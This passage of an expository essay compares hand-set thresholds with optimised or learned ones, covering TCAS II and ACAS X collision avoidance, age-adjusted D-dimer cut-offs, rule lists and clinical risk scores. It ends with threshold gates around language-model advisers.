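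*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as two steps. TCAS II first calculates where the airliner would pass the other aircraft if it climbed or descended at a standard 1,500 feet a minute, assuming a five-second pilot reaction time and a typical acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A climb would take the airliner about 320 feet above the other aircraft and a descent about 600 feet below, so TCAS II chooses the downward direction. It then selects the gentlest downward instruction that leaves the required gap, 350 feet at this altitude. Levelling off would leave only about 160 feet, so the pilots hear an instruction to descend.

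In the same encounter just above 10,000 feet, the instruction would come five seconds earlier, and just below 5,000 feet it would come five seconds later. The danger is the same just above and just below each of those altitudes. The designers accepted shorter warnings lower down because longer ones protect more airspace and so tend to produce more unnecessary alerts.

These rules have generally worked well, and few hand-set rule sets have a comparable record. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS II cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow the advice. Between 1970 and 2025, the rate of mid-air collisions per flight hour for jet airliners fell almost a hundredfold, though better air traffic control and training also contributed.

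The main complaint about TCAS II is unnecessary alerts. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports that more than 80% of its alerts came when the two aircraft were deliberately kept a safe distance apart. One common cause, as with STCA, is an aircraft that climbs quickly and then levels off. At cruising altitude, the threshold for a resolution advisory is 35 seconds. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute towards a level 1,000 feet below an airliner crosses this threshold when it is 1,167 feet below the airliner, because at that rate it would reach the airliner's height in 35 seconds. If the two are also close enough horizontally, TCAS II can instruct the airliner's pilots to manoeuvre because, unlike some versions of STCA, it has no information about cleared levels.

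### Parallel runways

Many airports have closely spaced parallel runways, which aircraft often approach side by side. Two airliners at 4,000 feet, lined up with runways 2,000 feet apart, are 0.33 NM from each other. That is inside the 0.35 NM at which TCAS II can issue a resolution advisory in that altitude band, even if the aircraft are not converging. If the runways are 3,000 feet apart, the aircraft are just outside the 0.48 NM limit for a traffic advisory, and drifting less than 100 feet closer together would bring them inside it.

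Turns onto the approach also cause problems. If an aircraft 0.6 NM away is turning towards the neighbouring runway with a closing speed of 120 knots, the time to closest approach is 18 seconds, below the 20-second threshold. TCAS II projects the aircraft's current path in a straight line and doesn't account for the pilot straightening out a few seconds later.

Smaller thresholds would reduce these alerts but would also weaken protection everywhere else at the same altitude. The inputs don't distinguish an unexpected aircraft 2,000 feet away, which is usually dangerous, from routine traffic at the same distance beside a parallel runway.

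Pilots on parallel approaches used to get repeated traffic advisories about the same aircraft because the advisory kept ending and restarting. A later version of the software addressed this by making the conditions for ending an advisory stricter. But EUROCONTROL still lists unnecessary resolution advisories on parallel approaches among the system's known anomalies.

Frequent alerts on closely spaced approaches lead pilots to use a cruder remedy, switching TCAS II to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. This turns off resolution advisories about all other aircraft, not just the one on the neighbouring approach. If a third aircraft strays into their path, the pilots will hear "Traffic, traffic" but no instruction. The third aircraft's crew may still receive an instruction if their own system is fully on, but not if they have also switched to the traffic-only mode.

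### Low altitude and the Washington collision

TCAS II automatically turns off its resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. On 29 January 2025, an airliner about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

The collision had several causes, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made 74 findings about it. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a helicopter route passed directly beneath an active approach path without adequate safeguards, and the FAA had not acted on data showing repeated close encounters there. The controllers had a heavy workload that night, and blocked radio transmissions kept the crews from hearing some instructions in full. The limit in TCAS II mattered only because all these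 other protections had failed.

According to the NTSB's full report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the airliner's system announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision, and the advisory stayed active until impact. The announcement did not include the helicopter's position, and the pilots were busy with the landing. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS II blocks them below 900 feet above the ground during a descent (1,100 feet during a climb). The airline trained its pilots to follow resolution advisories promptly, even if they contradicted the controller, so the NTSB thinks that the crew would probably have obeyed one and that this might have prevented the collision.

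The low-altitude limit dates from a time when the available transponders did not report whether an aircraft was flying or on the ground, so aircraft waiting to take off set off resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Katz and colleagues add that an early trial on airline flights led the designers to raise the limit. Modern transponders do report this information, which removes much of the original reason for the limit, but nobody adjusted it.

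Another hand-set threshold could have removed even the traffic advisory. When an aircraft's transponder replies in an older mode, TCAS II estimates the aircraft's height above the ground. If the estimate is below 360 feet, it treats the aircraft as on the ground and issues no advisories about it. The helicopter was at about 260 feet 48 seconds before the collision. Its transponder had switched from the older mode to a newer one about eight minutes earlier, probably because the crew changed the setting, which Army procedures prohibited in flight. If it had stayed in the older mode, the airliner's pilots might have had no warning.

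MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment. It ran each version at least 100 times with varying errors in the tracking data. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but followed a first resolution advisory after five seconds. The laboratory counted near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It estimated that about one in ten of these would be a real collision. ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for airliners, and ACAS Xr is an unfinished version for helicopters.

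| Airliner | Resolution advisories blocked below | Helicopter | Result compared with the real equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | 300 feet | no system | Near-collision risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa | current limit | no system | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa | 300 feet | no system | Near-collision risk more than 90% lower |
| TCAS II | current limit | ACAS Xr (draft) | Near-collision risk more than 50% lower |

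Lowering one limit in TCAS II would have reduced risk far more than replacing it with ACAS Xa and keeping the old limit. ACAS Xa improved on TCAS II only with the lower limit, when it removed most of the remaining risk.

These results cover a single encounter and measure only the benefit of a lower limit, not how many extra alerts pilots would get on ordinary approaches. There could be many near this airport, where airplanes and helicopters came within 1 NM horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. Most of these encounters would probably not meet the tighter low-altitude thresholds, but even a small share would add to the roughly 15 resolution advisories a month that pilots within 10 NM of the airport were already receiving. A false alert is also more disruptive at low altitude, because a pilot who has to climb at 400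 feet must usually abandon the landing.

In Recommendation A-26-34, the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether it is feasible to lower the limits for both kinds of advisory in ACAS Xa. If the evaluation finds that the change is safe, Recommendation A-26-35 says the FAA should require airlines to fit ACAS X with the lower limits to every aircraft that must now carry TCAS. Neither recommendation would lower the limit in TCAS II, although the simulation suggests that doing so would help.

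The ALERT Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the evaluation but send its results to a rule-making committee for consideration. The NTSB objects in an analysis of the bill that this does not fully implement the two recommendations.

### How ACAS X reaches its advice

TCAS II is hard to improve because its rules interact. Katz and colleagues write that any change to the logic or its numbers can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small change needs extensive analysis. According to Rosenkrans, Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, says only a small group of people really understand the code. MYCIN's builders had the same difficulty with a few hundred rules.

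ACAS X's designers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, rather than writing rules for when to alert. A computer then works out the advice with the lowest expected cost in every situation. This extends the cost-ratio method for hospital alerts to a system that can also wait a second and decide again.

For vertical advice, five quantities describe the situation: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and the advice already in force. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from each situation to any other in the next step. It assumes that the other aircraft speeds up or slows down vertically at random, with small changes more likely than large ones, and that the pilot's reaction time varies.

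The designers also set the penalties. In an example from Rosenkrans, a near-collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01, so 100 alerts are as bad as one near-collision. Strengthening an instruction or reversing it, say from "climb" to "descend", has its own penalty. A tiny reward for being clear of conflict favours ending an alert when the danger has passed.

The computer then uses dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works backwards. Here is an invented example with two decisions. With 20 seconds to go, the other aircraft is either still converging or moving clear, and the expected costs are as follows.

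| Situation with 20 seconds to go | Chance of near-collision if silent | Cost of silence | Chance of near-collision after alert | Cost of alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still converging | 20% | 0.20 | 2% | 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Moving clear | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.0105 |

With 20 seconds to go, the best choice is to alert if the aircraft is still converging, for a penalty of 0.03, and otherwise to stay silent, for a penalty of 0.001. The computer uses these two values to work out the best choice with 30 seconds to go. Suppose an alert at that point would leave a 0.1% chance of a near-collision. Its penalty is then 0.001 for that risk plus 0.01 for the alert itself, or 0.011. If there is a 10% chance that the other aircraft will still be converging ten seconds later, the penalty for waiting is 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0039, so the system should wait. If the chance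 is 50%, the penalty for waiting rises to 0.0155, and the system should alert at once. The computer derives the threshold between the two choices, a chance of about 34%, from the penalties and probabilities, so nobody has to set it by hand.

The real calculation does this for every combination of the five quantities, each divided into steps, and for every possible instruction. The manufacturer loads the resulting table of costs into the aircraft's equipment. ACAS X does no optimisation in flight. Every second, it looks up the current situation in the table and selects the action with the lowest cost. In one example from Rosenkrans, silence had a cost of 0.8 and levelling off 0.1, so the pilots would have heard an instruction to level off.

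Because its measurements contain errors, the system considers several possible situations and averages the penalties for each action, weighted by the probability of each situation. In the invented example, suppose that with 20 seconds to go there is only a 10% chance that the other aircraft is converging. The average penalty is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.021, for staying silent and about 0.012 for alerting, so the system alerts. TCAS II, by contrast, works from a single best estimate. In this example, a rule that acted only on the more likely situation would stay silent.

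The optimised table also contains behaviour that a person writing rules might not have thought of. Katz and colleagues show a simplified version for two aircraft in level flight at nearly the same height. If there is still enough time, the best action is to wait, because it isn't yet clear which aircraft will end up higher, and an early instruction might send the pilot the wrong way. The table also recommends nothing in a small region just before a collision, when neither climbing nor descending would help.

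### What people still set by hand

The 34% threshold in the example depends on the cost assigned to an alert. If the designers raise that cost from 0.01 to 0.02, the threshold rises to 51%, and pilots get fewer and later alerts. The physics of flight doesn't determine which figure is right. Castle describes adjusting the relative costs until the system behaves as the team wants.

Katz and colleagues report that tuning ACAS X took 15 months. The team repeatedly tested the system on simulated encounters, then changed the logic by hand or with an automated search. They had to find a balance between safety and alerts that regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations would all accept, although each group can want a different one.

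The designers also have to choose a model of aircraft motion. If real aircraft level off or turn more often than in the model, the table will be optimised for unrealistic traffic. The designers check for this with separate models of how aircraft behave near one another. An important set of these came from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental United States, and airspace elsewhere may differ. The team also tested the system in flight, first in 279 scripted encounters during development and then for nine months on flights across the United States with ordinary airline-type crews. The second trial showed that the traffic advisories needed changes. Other researchers have stress-tested ACAS X and applied formal proof to parts of it.

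Some rules remain outside the table. For example, ACAS X adds costs during flight to discourage descents near the ground and to stop two aircraft from choosing the same direction. Another such rule is the altitude limit on resolution advisories, which the designers of ACAS Xa carried over unchanged from TCAS II.

Parallel runways again needed special treatment. A table designed for general traffic has to allow for an aircraft suddenly turning or climbing towards its neighbour, so two aircraft flying side by side for several minutes look dangerous. The designers therefore added ACAS Xo, a set of modes for particular operations. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, says in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* that these modes prevent unwanted alerts on parallel approaches or when pilots are keeping apart by eye.

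One mode adapts the alerts for approaches to runways as little as 3,000 feet apart, and the other suppresses alerts about an aircraft that the crew has designated. This is a better remedy than the old switch, because the crew can suppress alerts about one aircraft and keep full protection against all others. But it relies on the crew to designate the right aircraft. A single optimised table, like a single set of thresholds, did not suit every situation, and someone still had to decide that parallel runways deserve separate settings.

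### How much better the table is

In simulations with different sets of encounters, the risk of collision was 17% to 54% lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the kind of traffic. The NTSB cites general FAA studies in which safety improved by 20% and alerts fell by 65%. The improvement in both is stronger evidence for the new method than either figure alone.

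In 2014, Castle reported that an earlier prototype had 40% to 60% of TCAS II's near-collision risk and gave 30% to 40% fewer alerts. He also mentioned simulations suggesting that the system might eventually be 10 to 20 times better at avoiding near-collisions, but the later results don't support this. If the two sets of tests were comparable, later tuning gave up some of the extra safety for far fewer alerts. However, they may not have been comparable, because both the encounters and the software changed.

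The table may not account for all of the improvement. ACAS X also uses the positions and speeds that many aircraft now broadcast from satellite navigation, which are more precise than TCAS II's own measurements of direction. Better-written rules using the same information would probably have achieved some of the improvement. The published comparisons don't separate the two effects, and all of them come from simulation. Airline service may reveal problems that the models left out, as it did for TCAS II.

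### Adoption

That experience has been slow to accumulate. American standards for ACAS Xa were complete in 2018, and international standards followed in November 2022. But European regulators did not accept the system until March 2025, and until then Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment that they couldn't certify for European airspace. According to the NTSB, no ACAS Xa system was in operation as of January 2026, and no hardware was available for the type of airliner that crashed at Washington.

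Airlines do not have to switch to ACAS X. The FAA has not certified new TCAS designs since March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely. The NTSB has asked the FAA to require ACAS X both on new aircraft and on existing ones that must carry TCAS. Without such a rule, both systems will be in use for many years. The designers planned for this, so both systems coordinate in the same way. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and signals the other not to climb or not to descend, so an airliner with the optimised table can still avoid one that follows the old rules.

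## Revising or replacing the rules themselves

ACAS X's designers could replace most of TCAS II's rules because they could simulate large numbers of aircraft encounters. A hospital has no comparable simulator for its patients. When moving a threshold isn't enough, the hospital can let the threshold vary with the patient, replace an abrupt cutoff with a gradual one, add exceptions, or learn new rules from its own records.

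### A cut-off that rises with age

If a patient seems fairly unlikely to have a clot in the lungs, a D-dimer result below the usual cut-off of 500 µg/L rules one out. But D-dimer rises with age even in people without clots. *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Van Es and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier study in which the test ruled out a clot in 60% of patients under 40 but only 5% of those over 80. Nearly all the older patients therefore needed a scan using a dye that can harm weak kidneys.

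A single higher number for older people did not work well. Fatah, Catella and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the D-dimer bar*, describe an early proposal to use 900 µg/L over the age of 70, which would have missed about 5% of clots. In 2010, researchers worked out the best cut-off for each ten-year age group and found that it rose steadily. They turned this into a formula:

cut-off = 500 µg/L below age 50, and age × 10 µg/L from age 50.

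A 78-year-old has a cut-off of 780. Both parts of the formula give 500 at age 50, so the cut-off does not jump at that age.

Age affects the appropriate cut-off in two opposing ways. Among patients with a suspected clot, the share who have one increases from 12% under 40 to 44% over 80, which by itself would justify a lower cut-off for older patients. But high readings are also much more common in older people without clots, so a reading of 600 is weaker evidence of a clot at 80 than at 40. Raising the cut-off with age, as the formula does, is safe only if the second effect outweighs the first.

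Righini's team tested this at 19 hospitals in four European countries. Of 3,346 patients with a suspected clot, 337 had a result between 500 and their own age-adjusted cut-off. Doctors sent them home without a scan or treatment for a clot. Over the next three months, 1 of the 331 patients in the analysis had a clot (0.3%). The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.7%, below the team's preset limit of 3%. Among patients aged 75 or over who seemed fairly unlikely to have a clot, the share who could avoid a scan rose from 6% to 30%.

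Le Gal, Robert-Ebadi and colleagues published a similar trial for leg clots, *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Deep Vein Thrombosis*, in January 2026. None of the 161 patients whose D-dimer levels fell between the two cut-offs had a clot in the following three months. The team had planned for 240 such patients, and 94 of the 161 had an ultrasound scan anyway, but those scans found no clots either. According to de Wit's *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician* (2026), a 2026 American guideline accepts the formula for lung clots in patients with a low or intermediate probability of having one.

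The right cut-off depends on the laboratory's test as well as the patient's age. Some tests report D-dimer in units twice as large as the usual ones, so their figures are half as large and the formula should multiply age by 5 instead of 10. A hospital that used 10 with such a test would set every older patient's cut-off twice as high as it should be. Tests that use the same units also disagree. Fatah and colleagues mention an 86-year-old with a lung clot whose results on five tests ranged from 590 to 1,170. All five were above the old cut-off of 500, but the lowest was well below the age-adjusted cut-off of 860, so raising the cut-off made the choice of test matter for this patient.

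A threshold can also depend on how likely a clot is before the test. Under a scheme called YEARS, doctors check for three things: signs of a leg clot, coughing up blood, and whether a lung clot is the most likely diagnosis. The cut-off is 1,000 if none applies and 500 otherwise. This follows the likelihood-ratio formula for choosing thresholds, in which stronger evidence is needed to justify action when a patient's starting risk is lower. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) reports pooled results for age adjustment and YEARS. The table shows missed clots, meaning those that appeared within three months of a negative result, as a share of patients with negative results.

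| Patients | Cut-off by age: missed clots | Cut-off by age: scans avoided | Cut-off by probability: missed clots | Cut-off by probability: scans avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 0.5% | 44% | 0.4% | 62% |
| Referred to hospital | 0.65% | 30% | 3.0% | 49% |
| In hospital or a nursing home | 1.7% | 15% | 4.1% | 19% |

In primary care, adjusting for probability looks better on both counts. Among 1,000 patients referred to hospital, however, it would avoid about 180 more scans than the age formula but miss about 13 more clots. Few doctors would accept one more missed clot for every 14 or 15 scans avoided. A rule that accounts for context can therefore still fail in a new setting if another part of that context changes.

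### Softer edges

The age formula changes the threshold, but the cutoff is still sharp. A 78-year-old with a reading of 779 goes home, and one with 781 has a scan.

A points score makes each input's threshold matter less, since no single reading decides the result. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, goes further by replacing the jump at each threshold with a slope. It treats a patient's breathing as fast to some degree between 0 and 1. Suppose this degree rises evenly from 0 at 18 breaths a minute to 1 at 23, and a ward multiplies it by the 2 points that NEWS2 gives for 21 to 24 breaths. A patient at 20 breaths gets 0.8 points and a patient at 21 gets 1.2, whereas NEWS2 would give them 0 and 2.

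The invented NEWS2 patient from earlier had 3 points from other readings. With the slope, one extra breath a minute raises the total from 3.8 to 4.2, instead of from 3 to 5. But this patient was breathing 22 times a minute, which now gives a total of 4.6, so the nurse would no longer call a doctor. The ward would have to lower its trigger, and some patients would then be just above or below the new trigger. Slopes are more useful when the advice can vary smoothly, as with the rate of a drip. Someone also has to set two numbers by hand for each slope, its start and its end, instead of one.

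Another option is to use two thresholds and ask for more information between them. The cost formula shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a false alert costs 1, a miss costs 5, and a further check that always gives the right answer costs k. For a patient with risk p, the expected costs are 5p for staying silent, 1 − p for alerting and k for checking. Checking is cheapest when

k/5 < p < 1 − k.

If the check costs half as much as a false alert, the middle band runs from 10% to 50%. If it costs more than five-sixths as much, there is no band, and the system should use a single threshold of about 17%. A less accurate check would also narrow the band.

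*Interpreting Near‐Threshold Age‐Adjusted D‐Dimer for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism in the Emergency Department* (Yıldırım, Bektaş and colleagues, 2026) covers 130 patients at a Turkish hospital whose D-dimer was within 100 µg/L of their age-adjusted cut-off. Ten of them (7.7%) had a lung clot, including 2 of the 7 aged 80 or over. The paper recommends reassessing patients in this range if doctors are still worried.

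That is sensible advice, but the figures exaggerate the danger of a result just below the cut-off. The 130 include patients just above it, who would have a scan anyway. Only 4 patients in the study had a clot and a result below their cut-off, so at least 6 of the 10 had results above it. Everyone in the study had had a scan, presumably often because a doctor already suspected a clot, and the researchers did not limit the study to patients with a low or intermediate probability of having one.

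### Exceptions from failed cases

Sometimes a rule gives the wrong advice because it omits a relevant fact, and changing its threshold or slope won't fix that. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen met this problem in the 1980s while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests for a laboratory. They concluded that experts explaining a decision mostly justify it for the case in front of them rather than describe a rule that holds everywhere. They proposed ripple-down rules, which keep each correction attached to the context in which the expert made it.

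In an invented example, a laboratory's rule is to report a mildly underactive thyroid if TSH (a hormone that stimulates the thyroid) is above 4 and thyroid hormone is normal. When an expert disagrees with the report for a new patient, the software shows that patient's case beside the one for which the expert originally wrote the rule.

| | Stored patient | New patient |
|---|---|---|
| TSH | 8 | 9 |
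| Thyroid hormone | Normal | Normal |
| Recent severe illness | No | Yes |
| Correct report | Mildly underactive thyroid | Probably temporary; repeat the test |

The expert has to choose a condition that is true of the new patient but not of the stored one. "TSH above 8.5" would qualify but makes no medical sense. The expert chooses "recent severe illness", and the software adds an exception with the new report. It checks the exception only when the original rule applies, so no other rule changes.

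The stored patient is a cornerstone case. Each correction adds another, and as someone writes a new exception, the ripple-down rules software checks that it doesn't change the earlier correct reports. MYCIN's builders wanted similar protection and recommended testing each new version on a library of patients.

The protection covers only stored cases. A patient who has been severely ill and really does have an underactive thyroid will now get the wrong report until an expert notices. Several other rules may need the same exception, and the expert must add it to each separately. If the laboratory changes its TSH test, someone has to find every exception that contains a TSH number.

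The method works best where experts regularly read the advice, as in a laboratory that reviews its reports. It is harder to use for ward alerts, because nobody routinely reviews the patients who did not trigger an alert.

### Rules and scores learned from data

A computer can also generate the rules. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) gives an example rule list for diabetes risk. If blood sugar is above 180, the risk is high. Otherwise, if body mass index is above 30, the risk is medium. Otherwise, if the patient is under 35 and exercises regularly, the risk is low, and for everyone else it is medium. The first rule that applies determines the risk level, so a doctor can follow the reasoning in seconds.

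*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents CORELS, a program that finds the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The penalty λ keeps the list short. If λ is 0.01, a three-rule list with 12% errors scores 0.15 and beats a five-rule list with 11% errors, which scores 0.16. If two opening rules already misclassify 14% of all cases, any list that begins with them must score at least 0.16, so the program can discard all those lists without trying them. On datasets with hundreds of possible rules and thousands of cases, it usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. These lists were as accurate as random forests, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees.

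The proof means that no other list built from the same candidate rules scores better on the same training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that CORELS only orders a set of rules fixed beforehand. If someone has divided age at 65, CORELS can't move the cutoff to 71, even if 71 would be better. The survey also describes a 2025 method that generates new candidate rules as it searches.

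The objective can also be wrong for rare events, because it counts a miss and a false alert equally. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and a rule catches 10 of them with 30 false alerts. The rule makes 40 errors, while never alerting makes only 20, so CORELS would select never alerting. But if a miss is as bad as five false alerts, the rule's weighted error total is 80, compared with 100 for never alerting. A method for rare events therefore needs a weight for misses, which people have to choose.

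Falling rule lists, which order groups from highest to lowest risk, can include such a weight. *Falling Trees* (2026) describes a search for many lists that score almost as well as the best one. Doctors could then pick a list that makes medical sense and avoid one that depends on an unreliable record. But *Fairwashing* (2019) warns that a company could also search for a list that makes an unfair model look fair.

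RiskSLIM, by Ustun and Rudin, learns a points score instead of a list. It looks for small whole-number points that predict risk well, and penalises each item it uses. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, changed the goal to net benefit, averaged over a range of thresholds. On eight public datasets, their scores did not have significantly higher net benefit than those from older methods, though they used fewer items than ordinary logistic regression. With only eight datasets, the test could have missed a modest improvement. The predicted event was common in all eight, with a base rate of at least 24%, and two of the tasks were spotting poisonous mushrooms and junk email. On several datasets, the solver ran out of time before proving it had found the best score.

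Chi and Birbil also prove a limit on how much worse a score can do on new cases than on its training data, but the limit is very loose for a hospital. With Chi and Birbil's settings, a ten-item score fitted to 1,000 patients could lose about 0.42 in net benefit and still be within the limit. That is more than the net benefit available on most wards. The limit also assumes that new patients come from the same population as the training data, and none of these methods offers any guarantee for another hospital.

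Neurologists used RiskSLIM to create 2HELPS2B, a learned score that predicts seizures from six features of a patient's history and brain-wave recording. They built it from continuous recordings. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 670 routine recordings in Taiwan. Routine recordings are usually much shorter, so a warning pattern has less time to appear. The same patient could get fewer points than from a continuous recording, and the risk originally assigned to that total might then be too low.

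### Does learned advice beat hand-set advice?

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson et al., 2024) compared how well six early warning scores predicted death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours, using the records of 362,926 stays at seven American hospitals.

| Score | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | Largely hand-set | 0.831 |
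| NEWS | Largely hand-set | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Learned | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned | 0.808 |
| MEWS | Hand-set | 0.757 |

The best score, eCART, was a learned one, but a chart that a nurse can add up by hand did better than Epic's index and about as well as the Rothman Index. Edelson is one of eCART's developers, so confirmation from other teams would be useful. The large gap between eCART and Epic's index, which is also learned, shows that learned models vary widely in quality. Epic's sepsis models also differ. The second version ranked patients far better in Wong and colleagues' tests than the first had in earlier studies.

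How staff respond to a score may matter more than a difference of a few hundredths in AUROC. Epic's Deterioration Index ranked fifth of the six scores, but it was the one the New Jersey hospitals used when deaths among high-risk patients fell.

An alert must also arrive early enough to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, where the first version of Epic's model ran at the recommended threshold of 6. Within the study's six-hour window, the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself. A learned model can produce such late alerts if its inputs include signs that doctors have already noticed.

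Evidence on deaths seems to favour machine-learning sepsis alerts over rule-based ones, but only indirectly. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pools 36 studies. Compared with usual care, the risk of death was 44% lower with machine-learning alerts and 27% lower with rule-based ones. These figures come from different hospitals, and only 6 of the studies were randomised trials. If the two estimates are independent, the risk of death with machine-learning alerts could be anywhere from about half the risk with rule-based alerts to slightly above it.

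A well-known result for TREWS, a learned sepsis alert, doesn't settle the question either, because it compares prompt and slow responses to the same system. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The patients who got a slow response may also have been harder to diagnose or treat.

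### Why simple rules can hold up

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave one explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared experts' predictions with those of two kinds of formula, one that used weights fitted to data and one that put all inputs on the same scale and weighted them equally. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome for three of his examples.

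| Prediction | Approximate number of cases | Experts | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 860 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades | 90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 110 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the experts every time, and beat the fitted weights in the two small samples. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and with few cases this noise can do more harm than the fitting does good. Equal weights are probably wrong too, but they avoid this noise because they aren't estimated from the sample.

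Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, makes a similar case for rules that ignore most of the information. In 1999, he and two colleagues tested a rule called take-the-best on 20 problems, such as guessing which of two cities has more people. The rule checks clues in order of reliability and decides on the first one that differs between the two options. On the data used for fitting, multiple regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%.

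These results justify simple weights when data are scarce, but not any particular hand-set threshold. An equally weighted score still needs a cut-off, which depends on the consequences of errors and on local patients. The advantage of simple weights also disappears as the data grow, as it did in Dawes's psychiatric example, and Epic can learn from far more patients than any one hospital. Gigerenzer's comparison was with ordinary regression, and newer methods that shrink unreliable weights towards zero lose less accuracy on new data.

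Equal weighting also works only if people choose the right inputs and know whether high or low values of each are bad. For temperature, both are dangerous, so NEWS2 gives points at both ends of the range. Its designers' medical knowledge therefore shaped the bands as well as the weights.

Language models might now supply some of that knowledge. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses them to build scores, and argues for checklists in which each item counts for one point because large totals are hard to remember at the bedside. Dawes's results suggest that giving each item one point may reduce accuracy only slightly when local data are scarce. Choosing the items is harder than weighting them, and a model can suggest a medically plausible item that a particular hospital records badly or rarely. Experts can remove implausible items by reading the list,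 but they need local records to find the ones that don't work at that hospital.

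## Thresholds and rules around language-model advisers

A language model can advise on almost any question, so nobody can write a rule for every case. Developers instead put fixed rules, often called gates, around the model. Gates control whether the model answers, whether it looks up documents first, whether the question goes to a person, and whether the reply is blocked. Most gates compare a score with a number, and the score usually comes from a model. Unlike a NEWS2 total of 5, which is based on a nurse's measurements of signs such as breathing and heart rate, a confidence of 0.5 comes from the model alone, so its meaning can change when the model, the wording of its instructions or its users change.

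BeliefRAG, a research system that answers factual questions from documents, has several such gates. *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) gives these default rules, which the system applies after each search.

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Discard weak passages and search again | Conflict between passages is at least 0.50, or reliability is below 0.30 |
| Answer | Chance of a correct answer is at least 0.50 |
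| Search again | Chance that another search would make the question answerable is at least 0.10 |
| Reword the search first | Novelty of the last results is below 0.20 |
| Give the best available answer or decline | Evidence is still insufficient and another search is unlikely to help |

The 0.50 threshold for answering applies to the estimated chance that this particular model will answer correctly. That chance may be high because the model can answer correctly without the documents, so the threshold is not a judgement about them. Pu refitted the estimate for a second model. The threshold worked fairly well across related sources of evidence, but a different kind of source could still make it invalid.

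### Thresholds that nobody set

A developer who only asks a model whether a patient should go to the emergency department still gets an answer based on an unstated threshold. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured this threshold by asking each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a decision, then finding the cost ratio that best explained the decisions. Across six models at three reasoning settings each, the default ratios moderately to strongly favoured avoiding missed emergencies, and changed with the reasoning setting.

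Stating a cost ratio in the instructions moved most models in the right direction. Some smaller models with reasoning turned off hardly responded, and the Claude models moved less than instructed. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead use a modest sample of locally reviewed cases to choose its own cut-off for the model's probabilities. Each model would need a separate cut-off because most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

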